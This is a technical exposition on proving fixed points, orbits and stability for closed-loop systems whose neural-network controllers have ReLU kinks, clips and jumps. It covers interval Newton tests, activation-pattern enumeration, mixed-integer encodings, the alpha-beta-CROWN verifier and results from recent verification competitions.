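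One can also remove the ReLU from the formula. The output y = max(0, z) is the only number with y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y·(y − z) = 0. Conditions of this form make up a complementarity problem. For the running example, with y the output of the neuron and x eliminated, they read

y ≥ 0, 3.4y + 1 − 2c ≥ 0, y·(3.4y + 1 − 2c) = 0.

At c = 0.5 both quantities are zero, which is how a solution on a kink appears in this form. *Numerical validation of solutions of linear complementarity problems* (1999) rewrites such problems as non-smooth equations and gives two tests for a box around an approximate solution. Passing the first guarantees that the box contains an exact solution, and passing the second guarantees that it contains none. *Numerical validation of solutions of complementarity problems* (2002) extends the approach to nonlinear problems, an extension that a simulator with sines and cosines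 would need.

### A root and a kink in the same place

Kearfott works through an example with an interval Newton test:

f(x) = |x² − x| − 2x + 2.

It has a zero at x = 1, where its slope also changes from −3 to −1. He starts from the interval [0.7, 1.1] with its midpoint, 0.9, as the center. There f(0.9) = 0.29 and the slope set is [−3, −1], so the Newton step gives

0.9 − 0.29/[−3, −1] ≈ [0.997, 1.19].

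Any zero in the starting interval must also lie in this one, so he keeps the intersection, [0.997, 1.1], and repeats.

| Step | Interval | Width | Ratio to previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.699999, 1.1000] | 0.40 | |
| 1 | [0.996666, 1.1000] | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | [0.996666, 1.0337] | 0.037 | 0.37 |
| 3 | [0.999461, 1.0102] | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| 4 | [0.999949, 1.0032] | 0.0033 | 0.30 |
| 5 | [0.999994, 1.0010] | 0.0011 | 0.33 |
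| 6 | [0.999999, 1.0003] | 0.00036 | 0.33 |

Up to step 2, one end of the interval does not move, because the Newton step extends past it. At step 3 both ends move inwards because the Newton step lies strictly inside the previous interval, which proves that a zero exists.

After the first few steps, each step shrinks the interval to about a third of its width. By then the zero lies almost at the left end, so the midpoint is to its right, at a distance d of about half the width. At the midpoint f is about −d, and dividing by [−3, −1] gives the new interval [1, 1 + 2d/3], whose width, 2d/3, is about a third of the old width.

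For a smooth function, halving the interval would roughly halve the width of the slope set. The interval's width would then shrink quadratically, so an interval of width 0.01 might be followed by one of width about 0.0001. At a kink, the slope set stays at [−3, −1] however small the interval becomes. Kearfott gives this as the reason for the linear convergence. It also explains why the method sometimes fails altogether, since shrinking the interval cannot narrow a slope set that is too wide.

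His general theorem is too pessimistic for this example because it bounds the ratio of successive widths by about 3/2, which doesn't guarantee that the widths shrink. He gets a useful bound only by inserting the computed value of |f| at the second step.

The claim that existence and uniqueness "can always be verified" for non-smooth functions, given a sufficiently accurate candidate, is too optimistic. The supporting theorem also requires that half the spread of the matrix set, multiplied by the norm of the inverse of its midpoint, be below 1. This product is 0.5 for f and 0.545 for the running example. For |x|, the slope set at zero is [−1, 1], whose midpoint is zero and has no inverse, so the test cannot succeed however accurate the candidate is.

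### Kinks in several coordinates

With several coordinates, an interval matrix can contain singular matrices although the generalized Jacobian contains none. Let m = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and

G(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2m, x₂ + 2m).

The function's Jacobian is the identity where x₁ < x₂, and has rows (3, −2) and (2, −1) where x₁ > x₂. Both matrices have determinant 1, and so does every weighted average of them. The interval matrix that encloses them has rows ([1, 3], [−2, 0]) and ([0, 2], [−1, 1]). It also contains the singular matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the test fails on every box around the origin.

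A change of coordinates solves the problem. With u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + x₂, the function becomes (u, v + 4·max(0, u)), and the interval matrix has rows (1, 0) and ([0, 4], 1). Every matrix in it has determinant 1. The Krawczyk test then maps the box |u| ≤ r, |v| ≤ R to the set where u = 0 and |v| ≤ 2r. The test succeeds if R > 2r, so the box must be more than twice as long in v as in u.

When the solution lies on the kink of a single ReLU, it is easy to check whether such a repair is possible. Crossing the kink changes the Jacobian by a matrix of rank one, because the two pieces agree along the surface between them. The determinant therefore varies linearly from one side to the other. If it has the same sign on both sides, it is never zero in between, so every matrix in the generalized Jacobian is invertible. A theorem by Francis Clarke then guarantees that G is one-to-one near the solution.

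De Oliveira and Ferreira study a version of Newton's method that can be used to find the candidate. Each step uses any matrix from the generalized Jacobian at the current point, and their convergence theorem assumes the same condition, that every matrix in the generalized Jacobian at the solution is invertible. In the running example, one step from 0.9 or 1.1 gives exactly x = 1.

### Using continuity alone

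Rump's test needs no Lipschitz constant. He demonstrates it on a Weierstrass function, an infinite sum of sine waves with increasing frequency and decreasing amplitude that is continuous everywhere but differentiable nowhere. His program evaluates a finite number of the waves and adds an interval that contains the sum of the rest. It treats that interval as a constant with slope zero, so only the finite sum contributes to the slope matrices.

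Rump uses this function in a system of two equations in two unknowns. He encloses the eleven zeros visible in a plot of one small square, and another that the plot doesn't show. In a much smaller square, some zeros agree in their first ten decimal places. A single enclosure may contain infinitely many zeros, so uniqueness can't be proved.

The same device is useful for a controller that the prover knows only approximately, for instance from printed coefficients. Suppose the true G in the running example with c = 0.5 differs from the formula by some continuous function that never exceeds 0.001 in size. Then T moves the point 1 by at most 0.001/1.1, and there is a fixed point within 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of 1. It may no longer be the only one. (A smooth approximation of a kinked controller can go through the same argument, with the difference between the two as the error.)

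Topological degree is another way to use continuity. In one dimension, it amounts to a change of sign. With c = 0.5, G(0.9) = −0.05 and G(1.1) = 0.17, so G has a zero between 0.9 and 1.1, whatever its slopes are. In higher dimensions, the degree is a whole number that depends only on the values of G on the boundary of the box. If the degree is nonzero, the box contains a zero of G.

Kearfott, in *On Existence and Uniqueness Verification for Non-Smooth Functions*, a later article, tests how well this works at kinks. His first kinked example has three equations:

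- f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃,
- f₂ = −x₂ + x₃³ for x₂ ≥ 0, and −5x₂ + x₃³ otherwise,
- f₃ = x₂ + x₃³ for x₂ ≥ 0, and 0.1x₂ + x₃³ otherwise.

The system has a zero at the origin, but an interval Newton test cannot prove it because the Jacobian enclosure contains singular matrices. These matrices come from the cubic terms, whose derivatives vanish at zero, and would be there even without the kink. Kearfott instead uses the non-zero topological degree to prove that a zero exists in a box with half-widths 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

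Kearfott's method avoids searching the whole boundary of the box by combining the equations so that most faces obviously contain no zeros of a reduced system. This shortcut fails when he changes the coefficient of x₂ in f₁ to 10 for x₂ < 0. On the face x₁ = −0.02, the interval enclosure of the combined first equation is then about [−0.11, 0.07], which includes zero. Kearfott states that the exact range also includes zero, but he uses a wrong coefficient for x₂ < 0 (−4.83 instead of 0.83). The exact range is about [−0.038, −0.010], so the failure comes only from overestimation. Shrinking the whole box doesn't help, because the enclosure shrinks in proportion and still includes zero. Lengthening only the first side does help, at least on this face. With a half-width of 0.1, the enclosure becomes about [−0.192, −0.008], which excludes zero.

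Without the shortcut, the program has to search every face, and Kearfott says the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. The stacked system for the 28-step pendulum orbit has 56 unknowns, so its box has 112 faces with 55 dimensions each. Degree arguments therefore suit fixed points of closed loops with few state variables, while the Krawczyk test is more realistic for long orbits. The worked examples with kinks in Kearfott's two articles have at most three variables, so they provide little evidence of how either test would perform on a large controller.

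### When an arbitrarily small error decides

Some solutions on a kink are beyond all these tests. Change the running example to

x⁺ = 0.5x − μ + max(0, x).

Now G(x) = μ − 0.5|x|. For μ > 0 it has two zeros, at −2μ and 2μ. They merge at x = 0 when μ = 0, and for μ < 0 G has none. In the closed loop, a run that starts at zero settles at −2μ when μ is slightly positive, but when μ is slightly negative the state increases at every step without limit.

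At μ = 0 the slope set is [−0.5, 0.5], which contains zero, so interval Newton and Krawczyk fail. G has the same sign on both sides of the kink, so the degree is zero. Smaller boxes and more digits can't help, because any method that tolerates a small error in G would also have to prove that a fixed point exists for slightly negative μ, where there is none. The case μ = 0 can only be proved by showing algebraically that G(0) = 0 exactly, and that proof covers only this value of μ.

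Smooth maps have the same problem where their Jacobian is singular, as with μ − x² at μ = 0. But when μ is small, the zeros are much closer to the kink in the kinked case than to the critical point in the smooth case. At μ = 10⁻⁶, the zeros of μ − x² are 0.001 from the critical point, while those of μ − 0.5|x| are only 0.000002 from the kink. A proof for smooth maps works for both, but its box has to be 500 times smaller in the kinked case.

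A border-collision bifurcation is a change in a map's behavior that occurs when a varying parameter moves a fixed point or periodic orbit onto a kink. In one dimension, the effect on a fixed point depends on the slopes of g on the two sides of the kink. If both slopes are below 1, or both above 1, the fixed point passes through the kink, and the Krawczyk test can be used to track it throughout. If one slope is below 1 and the other above, two fixed points meet at the kink and disappear. In several dimensions, the first case occurs when the determinants of I − J₁ and I − J₂ have the same sign, and the second when their signs differ, where J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of g on the two sides.

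The running example undergoes a border collision at c = 0.5, where the fixed point passes from one side of the kink to the other. Nothing else happens, because the slopes on the two sides are 0.5 and −0.7. If the neuron's weight is 2 instead of 1.2, the slope above the kink is −1.5. The fixed point still crosses the kink, and the Krawczyk test still proves that it exists for every c, with q = 2/3. But above c = 0.5 it is unstable, and runs settle into a cycle of two states, one on each side of the kink. At c = 1 these are about 1.429 and 0.857. So a proof that a fixed point persists through a border collision does not establish that runs converge to it.

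### What survives at a jump

A box that contains a jump has no bounded Lipschitz set, for the same reason that it has no Lipschitz constant. A slope set can still be bounded if its center is away from the jump, but using it can lead to a false proof that a solution exists. For example, the thermostat-like rule (0.5x + 1 for x < 1, and 0.5x for x ≥ 1) can have a bounded slope set even though it has no fixed point.

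Take the box [−0.5, 3.5] with center 1.5. There G = 0.75, and the slopes from the center to all other points of the graph lie in [0.5, 2.5], including those across the jump. The interval Newton step gives

1.5 − 0.75/[0.5, 2.5] = [0, 1.2].

This lies inside the box, so a program would report a fixed point. But the interval contains a jump at x = 1, where G goes from −0.5 to 0.5 without passing through zero, and the theorem behind the test requires continuity.

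Kearfott uses such slopes deliberately. In optimization, the minimum of a kinked function can lie where its gradient jumps across zero, so it is useful to have a method that finds either a zero or a jump. In his example, he applies the method to the gradient of max(2 − x², x²) on [1, 5] and gets the interval [0, 2.7]. He claims that this interval lies inside [1, 5], which would prove that there is a critical point, but it extends below 1, so the inclusion fails.

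For a closed loop with jumps, the sound approach is to keep every box within one piece of the piecewise map. This works for the cycle between 2/3 and 4/3 that the thermostat-like rule produces.

The alternative is to redefine what counts as a solution. For differential equations, Aleksei Filippov proposed replacing the right-hand side at a jump with the set of all averages of its values on the two sides. A trajectory may then follow any of these averages, and it can slide along the surface where the jump occurs. Chaos in such systems can be proved without computer assistance. *Chaos induced by sliding phenomena in Filippov systems* (2016) does so by analyzing where Filippov trajectories return to a short curve at the edge of the sliding region.

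The thermostat-like rule is the explicit Euler scheme with step h = 0.5 for a system in which x′ = 2 − x below the threshold and x′ = −x above it. At x = 1 the two sides give 1 and −1, and their averages include 0, so x = 1 is a rest state in Filippov's sense. Instead of resting there, the simulated system alternates between 2(1 − h)/(2 − h) and 2/(2 − h), which at h = 0.05 are about 0.974 and 1.026. The two states approach 1 as the step shrinks, but at any positive step size a proof about the Filippov rest state applies only to the differential equation, not to the simulator.

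## Splitting the controller into pieces that are each linear

The proofs so far start from one candidate fixed point and a small box around it, and they avoid or tolerate any kink in the box. The kinks of a ReLU controller divide the state space into regions where the controller is affine, so a program can instead check these regions one by one. This can find every fixed point in a large part of the state space, or prove that there is none, without a candidate.

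### One linear system per activation pattern

An activation pattern lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. With the pattern fixed, each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a = Kx + k for some matrix K and vector k. Suppose the plant (the system without its controller) is linear too, with x⁺ = Px + Ba + d. A fixed point with this pattern then satisfies

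(I − P − BK)·x = Bk + d.

This is an ordinary linear system. Its solution is a fixed point of the closed loop only if it produces the activation pattern we assumed, so we then feed the solution to the network and check the sign of every unit's input.

The running example has one unit and therefore two patterns.

| Pattern | Equation | Solution for c = 1 | Solution for c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (x ≤ 1) | x = 0.5x + c | 2, rejected | 1, accepted |
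| On (x ≥ 1) | x = −0.7x + c + 1.2 | 1.294, accepted | 1, accepted |

With c = 0.5, both patterns give x = 1, because the two formulas have the same value at the kink. The sign check has to allow zero in both patterns. If it used strict inequalities, it would reject x = 1 in both, and the program would report that no fixed point exists.

Enumeration also settles the case that every error-tolerant test failed on, x⁺ = 0.5x − μ + max(0, x) with μ = 0. Both patterns give exactly x = 0, which a program can confirm in rational arithmetic.

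The neurons can have a different on/off pattern at each step of a periodic orbit. In the running example with c = 1 and the neuron's weight raised to 2, two steps allow four combinations. Off-off gives x = 2, which fails the sign check, and on-on gives the fixed point at 1.2. The two mixed combinations both give the cycle mentioned earlier, each starting from a different one of its two states, so it is the only cycle of two states.

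### How many patterns there are

A network with n units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but most cannot occur. If the network has two inputs, each first-layer unit switches along a line in the input plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Ten units give at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns, so enumerating the regions is realistic for a small controller.

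Splitting the controller into linear pieces soon becomes impractical. With four inputs, a first layer of 400 units can divide the input space into about 1.06 billion regions, and a second layer divides these further. Long orbits are worse, because with 56 regions per step, a 28-step orbit has up to 56²⁸ (about 10⁴⁹) combinations.

But if simulation has already supplied a candidate orbit, the program needs only that orbit's pattern. With a linear plant, proving that the orbit exists then requires solving a single linear system and checking signs. The large numbers matter when the claim is about all orbits or a whole region.

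### A ReLU as a yes-or-no variable

Instead of listing patterns, one can leave the choice to an optimization solver. Let z be a unit's input and y its output, and suppose z certainly lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. A variable β that may only be 0 or 1 then describes the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·β, y ≤ z − l·(1 − β).

If β = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If β = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. Everything is linear except the requirement that β be 0 or 1, so the closed loop becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem type with mature solvers. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, use this encoding for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, where the version above has zero slope.

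The solver needs the limits l and u beforehand. Wang and colleagues mention computing them with interval arithmetic, a linear program or another mixed-integer program. Tighter limits are worth some effort because they can show that more units are stable, meaning always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0), and stable units need no β.

If β may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve but admits some false outputs. Eliminating β leaves

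y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle. The graph of ReLU forms two of its sides, and the third joins the ends of the graph. The gap is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). This bound is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] but only about 0.09 for [−0.1, 1], so the triangle loses little accuracy when the interval extends only slightly past zero on one side.

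Clipping needs no new machinery, because

clip(a) = −2 + max(0, a + 2) − max(0, a − 2)

for the limits −2 and 2. Below −2 both ReLUs are zero. Between the limits only the first is on, and the sum is a. Above 2 both are on, and the sum is 2. The pendulum's two clips therefore add four ReLUs to each step. Only three of the four patterns of a pair can occur, since a − 2 cannot be positive when a + 2 is negative, and the extra condition β₂ ≤ β₁ removes the fourth.

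### Linear bounds from the output back to the input

The fastest current verifiers mostly avoid solving linear programs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of them, α,β-CROWN, works. It replaces every ReLU that might switch with one line above it and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool substitutes these lines layer by layer, working backwards from the output, until only the input remains.

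Here is the calculation for the running example with c = 1 and x in [0.5, 1.5], a box with the kink in the middle. The unit's input z = x − 1 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the upper line is y ≤ 0.5x − 0.25. Since the closed loop contains −1.2y, the upper line gives the lower bound:

g(x) ≥ 0.5x + 1 − 1.2·(0.5x − 0.25) = 1.3 − 0.1x ≥ 1.15.

The lower line gives the upper bound g(x) ≤ 0.5x + 1 − 1.2α·(x − 1). The largest value of this bound is 1.75 with α = 0, 1.85 with α = 1, and 1.5 with α = 5/12, where the terms in x cancel. The resulting interval, [1.15, 1.5], is the exact range of g. It lies inside the box [0.5, 1.5], so by Brouwer's theorem the box contains a fixed point, despite the kink. Interval arithmetic gives [0.65, 1.75], which extends beyond the box.

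The choice of α matters. The tool α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient steps, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of a yearly contest between verifiers.

Linear bounds also remove some of the false alarms described earlier. For ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) on [0, 1.5], both units are always on, so the bound is (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, and the interval doesn't need to be split. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

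### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the others again.

A verifier can split on the input or on a unit. An input split cuts the input box in half, either along its longest side or along the side where the width times the slope of the linear bound is largest. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, and they process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

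Splitting a unit creates two copies of the problem, one with the added condition z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. The unit is linear in each copy, so its triangle shrinks to a line and its error disappears. The condition can also narrow the inputs of other units until they no longer switch. Once every unit that might switch has been split, each remaining part has a single activation pattern, and the network is affine there. Branch and bound therefore enumerates activation patterns and stops exploring a branch as soon as the bounds settle it, though in the worst case it still visits every pattern.

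Input splits suit closed loops with few state variables, and unit splits suit large networks with many inputs. PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, follows roughly this rule.

To rule out fixed points, the verifier has to show that in every part at least one coordinate of G(x) = x − g(x) is non-zero. It cannot do this near an actual fixed point, where G passes through zero, but a Newton-type proof can cover that region. For the running example with c = 1, the earlier proof showed that the fixed point is unique between about 1 and 1.588. Branch and bound then only has to cover, say, [0, 1.1], where G is at most −0.33, and [1.5, 2], where G is at least 0.35. Together the two methods prove that [0, 2] contains exactly one fixed point.

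### Local Lipschitz constants

Both Newton-type theorems need a bound on the Jacobians in a box, called Z2 in the smooth version and q in the version for kinks. If one activation pattern holds throughout the box, the network's Jacobian is constant there and adds nothing to the variation. Otherwise, the network's exact Lipschitz constant on the box is the largest norm among the Jacobians of the patterns that occur there, excluding patterns that hold only on a boundary.

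Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis showed in 2020 how to compute this number exactly, with a mixed-integer program that encodes the network and its derivatives together. They also proved that even approximating it is hard in the worst case.

Even a rough estimate of a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute in general, because it can be used to solve 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to a formula's variables satisfies all of its conditions. A ReLU network can start from 1, subtract at least 1 if any condition fails, subtract a steep penalty for inputs between 0 and 1, and pass the result through a final ReLU. If the formula has no solution, the output is 0 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. If it has one, the output is 1 at the solution and 0 at the center of the input cube, so the constant is positive. A method that estimated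 the constant to within even a factor of a million would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

Such hardness results concern the worst case. The 2026 competition had a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

In practice, people usually settle for an upper bound. The crudest method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices and ignores the box. A better one encloses the slope of each unit and applies the chain rule. Li and colleagues add the chain rule to the computation, so the tool bounds the Jacobian like any other output. The clip, written as two ReLUs, shows how much these bounds can differ.

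| Box for a | Product of norms | Slopes by interval chain rule | True slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | At most 2 | [−1, 1] | 0 and 1 |
| [−1, 1] | At most 2 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 4] | At most 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the interval chain rule computes [0, 1] − [0, 1], as if the second ReLU could be on while the first is off. The maximum absolute slope, 1, is correct, but the false negative slopes can make a proof fail. For the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x − clip(x) on [−3, 3], the interval slopes put the derivative of G in [−0.5, 1.5], which contains zero, so the Krawczyk test fails. Splitting the box at −2 and 2 gives the true slopes, which put the derivative in [0.5, 1.5]. With A = 1, this gives q = 0.5, and the test succeeds.

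### Thresholds and tolerances

Mixed-integer programs can describe jumps as well as kinks, but solvers do not handle strict inequalities. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5 if x < 1, and x⁺ = 0.5x otherwise.

The first branch applies for x < 1 and has its fixed point at x = 1, while the second applies for x ≥ 1 and has its fixed point at x = 0. Neither point lies in its own branch's region, so there is no fixed point. But a solver must replace x < 1 by x ≤ 1, and then it reports x = 1 as a fixed point. Using x ≤ 1 − ε instead avoids this, but the proof then doesn't cover the states between 1 − ε and 1. The problem doesn't arise at a kink, because both branches give the same value there.

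Rounding tolerances can cause errors even for ordinary ReLUs. By default, Gurobi, a commercial solver that several verifiers use, accepts any β within 0.00001 of a whole number. If u = 1,000, the condition y ≤ u·β then allows a unit that should be off to output 0.01. When proving that a solution exists, a verifier can avoid this problem by taking only the pattern from the solver and solving the linear system again in interval or rational arithmetic. A claim that no solution exists is harder to recheck because it depends on every branch of the search.

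The competitions ran into the same issue. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) scored the tools twice, checking counterexamples first exactly and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples the network and does not give sound proofs. But a tolerance can also penalize a correct proof, because it accepts counterexamples that narrowly fail the exact check. In 2026 the organizers therefore stopped using such near misses as evidence against other tools.

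### Sines, products and division

The pendulum's plant contains sin θ, so the closed loop is not piecewise linear and no finite list of linear systems describes it exactly. Linear functions can still bound the sine on each piece. Where the sine is concave, the line through the piece's end points lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. Near θ = π/2, the largest gap between the curve and the lower line is about 0.00125 for a piece of width 0.1, and halving the width divides this gap by four. For a ReLU with its kink in the middle of the piece, halving the width only halves the gap, so the kinks often cause most of the error in small boxes.

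For a product xy, Li and colleagues use the McCormick inequalities, two planes below the product and two above. At best these leave a gap of a quarter of the product of the two widths. Division is harder. On an interval from l to u with l > 0, the line through the end points of 1/z lies above the curve by at most

(1/√l − 1/√u)².

This is about 0.002 on [1, 1.1] but about 0.86 on [0.1, 0.2], which has the same width, and it grows without limit as l approaches zero. No finite bound exists on a box that contains the pole, so a verifier that keeps splitting will never finish. For Landajuela's formula, one can cut out a thin strip around the horizontal angle and use only the fact that the clipped torque lies in [−2, 2] there. This is enough to bound the next state, but not to obtain a Lipschitz constant.

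Wang and colleagues represent the plant itself by a leaky ReLU network, which makes the whole closed loop piecewise linear. The proof then applies to this model of the plant, and it carries over to the original plant only with a bound on the difference between the two.

### What the competitions show

In *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), Everett described exact mixed-integer solutions as often too slow for networks of reasonable size. The tools have improved a great deal since. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and the 2026 results fit that observation.

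| 2026 benchmark | Network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision warnings for aircraft | 300 ReLU units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18, all proved |
| Power grid, with sines and sigmoids | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | 68 of 69 |
| Classifiers trained to be robust, chosen partly for difficulty | Seven-layer convolutional networks | 38 of 60 |
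| Traffic signs, with a sign function in the network | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, none proved |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its units can switch within the input region than on how many parameters it has. One benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more switching units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

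The traffic-sign result is the most relevant one for controllers with jumps. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of these networks, but 36 of them were false and so could not be proved. No tool settled the other nine. If-then rules are also hard to verify. One database benchmark had a network that chose which of several other networks to run, but its designers replaced them all with one larger network because verifiers had trouble with the switch. Li and colleagues' incomplete list of operations for α,β-CROWN includes division, sine, cosine, square root, maximum and absolute value, but not comparison, rounding or inverse cosine.

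The large cart-pole controller of Cyranka and colleagues, with 120,000 weights between its two hidden layers, is well within the size range. A proof about its orbits is a different kind of problem, because it has to cover many steps at once and a plant whose equations contain sines and a division. No benchmark described in either report involves a periodic orbit. The closest benchmarks concern control certificates, including one on Lyapunov functions.

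A verdict from one of these tools is also weaker than a computer-assisted proof. The organizers rarely know the right answer, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small image transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while no other tool claimed more than 123. No tool found a counterexample to ACT's claims, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked wrong. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the tools compute with rounded numbers. For a rigorous result, one can save the boxes and patterns at which the search stopped, check that they cover the whole region, and recompute each final bound in interval arithmetic.

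## Stability and safety proofs across switching surfaces

A fixed-point proof establishes that one orbit exists, but a controller's designer usually wants to know that every run starting in some region converges to the target, or that none reaches a forbidden state. Lyapunov functions can prove convergence, and reachable sets can prove that runs avoid forbidden states. Neither method requires a continuously differentiable (C1) map, but both need extra care at a switching surface, the set of states where a kink or jump occurs.

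### Lyapunov functions in discrete time

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. For a simulator that advances in steps, the last condition is

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

This contains no derivative, so kinks in the controller or in V itself only loosen the verifier's bounds until it splits the box.

A kink in V can even be useful. Take the running example with c = 0.5 and the neuron's weight raised to 2, so that the fixed point x = 1 lies on the kink and the slopes are 0.5 below it and −1.5 above. The obvious choice V = |x − 1| fails, because one step from 1.1 leads to 0.85, which is further away. But

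V(x) = max(0, x − 1) + 0.5·max(0, 1 − x)

works. A state at distance d above the fixed point moves to distance 1.5d below it, and V goes from d to 0.75d. A state at distance d below moves to 0.5d below, and V goes from 0.5d to 0.25d. V therefore falls by at least a quarter at every step, and all runs converge to x = 1. The contraction theorem cannot prove this with the ordinary distance, because the Lipschitz constant is 1.5.

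Jumps do cause a problem. Consider

x⁺ = x/2 if x ≤ 1, and x⁺ = (x + 1)/2 otherwise.

The only fixed point is 0, and V = |x| falls at every other state. Yet a run from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and converges to 1, so it never gets near the target. The decreases become smaller and smaller as the run approaches the jump. The remedy is to require that V fall by a fixed fraction κ,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

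which is the form that Li and colleagues use. After n steps V is then at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value, whether or not g is continuous. The example fails this test just above x = 1, as it should.

Runs must also stay inside the region where the verifier checked the condition. For a box B and a level ρ, Li and colleagues therefore check that every x in B either has V(x) ≥ ρ, or has V falling by the required fraction and g(x) still in B. If this check succeeds, every run that starts in B with V below ρ stays there and converges. These starting states belong to the region of attraction, the set of all states from which runs converge to the target.

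### Input limits

A limit on the controller's output can change the answer completely, so the verifier has to include the clip in g. Take

x⁺ = 1.5x − clip(x), with limits −1 and 1.

Without the clip, the map is 0.5x and every run converges to zero. With the clip, the map above x = 1 is 1.5x − 1, which has another fixed point at x = 2, and every run that starts above 2 grows without bound. V = |x| decreases only between −2 and 2. With κ = 0.1, the check succeeds up to |x| = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so the proved region is slightly smaller than the true one.

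A verifier can represent the clip as two ReLUs, as described earlier, or as a single operation, such as "hardtanh" in α,β-CROWN.

For safety proofs, Li and colleagues also encode input limits another way, by having the verifier compare only the corners of a polytope of permitted actions. The proof has to show that a barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, cannot fall below zero. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, the rate of change of h is linear in the action, so its largest value over the polytope occurs at a corner. This proves that some permitted action keeps the state safe, but not that the network chooses that action.

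### The hole around the target

Verification gets harder near the target because both sides of the Lyapunov condition approach zero there. No box containing the target can satisfy the strict inequality, and the boxes around it must be smaller the closer they are to it.

In the running example, V(g(x)) = 0.75(x − 1) for x above the kink. Suppose an interval check bounds the two sides of the condition separately on the box from 1 + d to 1 + d + w. It succeeds only if 0.75(d + w) < d, so the width w must be less than a third of the distance d. Covering the states from distance 1 down to 10⁻⁶ takes 49 boxes, and each further factor of ten takes about eight more, so no finite number of boxes reaches the target.

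Rounding errors also eventually stop the process. Many smooth Lyapunov functions grow like d², where d is the distance from the target, so the decrease to verify is also of order d². Rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷, typical of single precision, are as large as this decrease when d is roughly 0.0003. If V has a kink at the target and grows linearly, the same errors matter only within about 10⁻⁷ of the target.

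Most tools therefore leave out a small region around the target, which weakens the conclusion. For two levels c₁ < c₂, the continuous-time theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial proves that every run starting in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but it does not prove convergence to the target.

Another option is to allow a small tolerance, as in their discrete-time code example, where V(g(x)) may exceed (1 − κ)·V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, runs end up in or arbitrarily close to the set V ≤ 10⁻⁵, because V must fall wherever 0.1·V exceeds the tolerance. If κ were zero, the tolerance would make the result useless, because V could rise by nearly 10⁻⁶ at every step.

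A separate argument can cover the hole around the target. If the map is smooth near the target, bounding its Jacobian over a small box may show that the map is a contraction there. If the map and V are piecewise affine and the target lies on a kink, the condition may hold at every distance from the target. In the running example, the factors 0.75 and 0.5 do not depend on the distance d, so no hole is needed.

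The Lyapunov function V must also be zero exactly at the fixed point. Landajuela's formula holds the pendulum about one degree away from upright, so a V centred on the upright position would fail for this controller, and smaller boxes would not help. A Newton-type proof can locate the true fixed point to many digits, and the hole around it then only has to contain the remaining uncertainty.

### Gradients at a kink

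In continuous time there is no next state to compare with. The state moves with velocity f(x, π(x)), and V falls if

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. If V is a ReLU network, it has no gradient on its kinks.

When the velocity is a continuous function of the state, it is enough to check each piece of V, including its boundary. If x lies on the boundary between several pieces, a short step from x in the direction of the velocity stays within one of them. V is affine on that piece, so it initially changes at the rate given by the piece's gradient, and the check of that piece already covered x. A controller with ReLUs and clips is continuous, so it does not make the velocity discontinuous.

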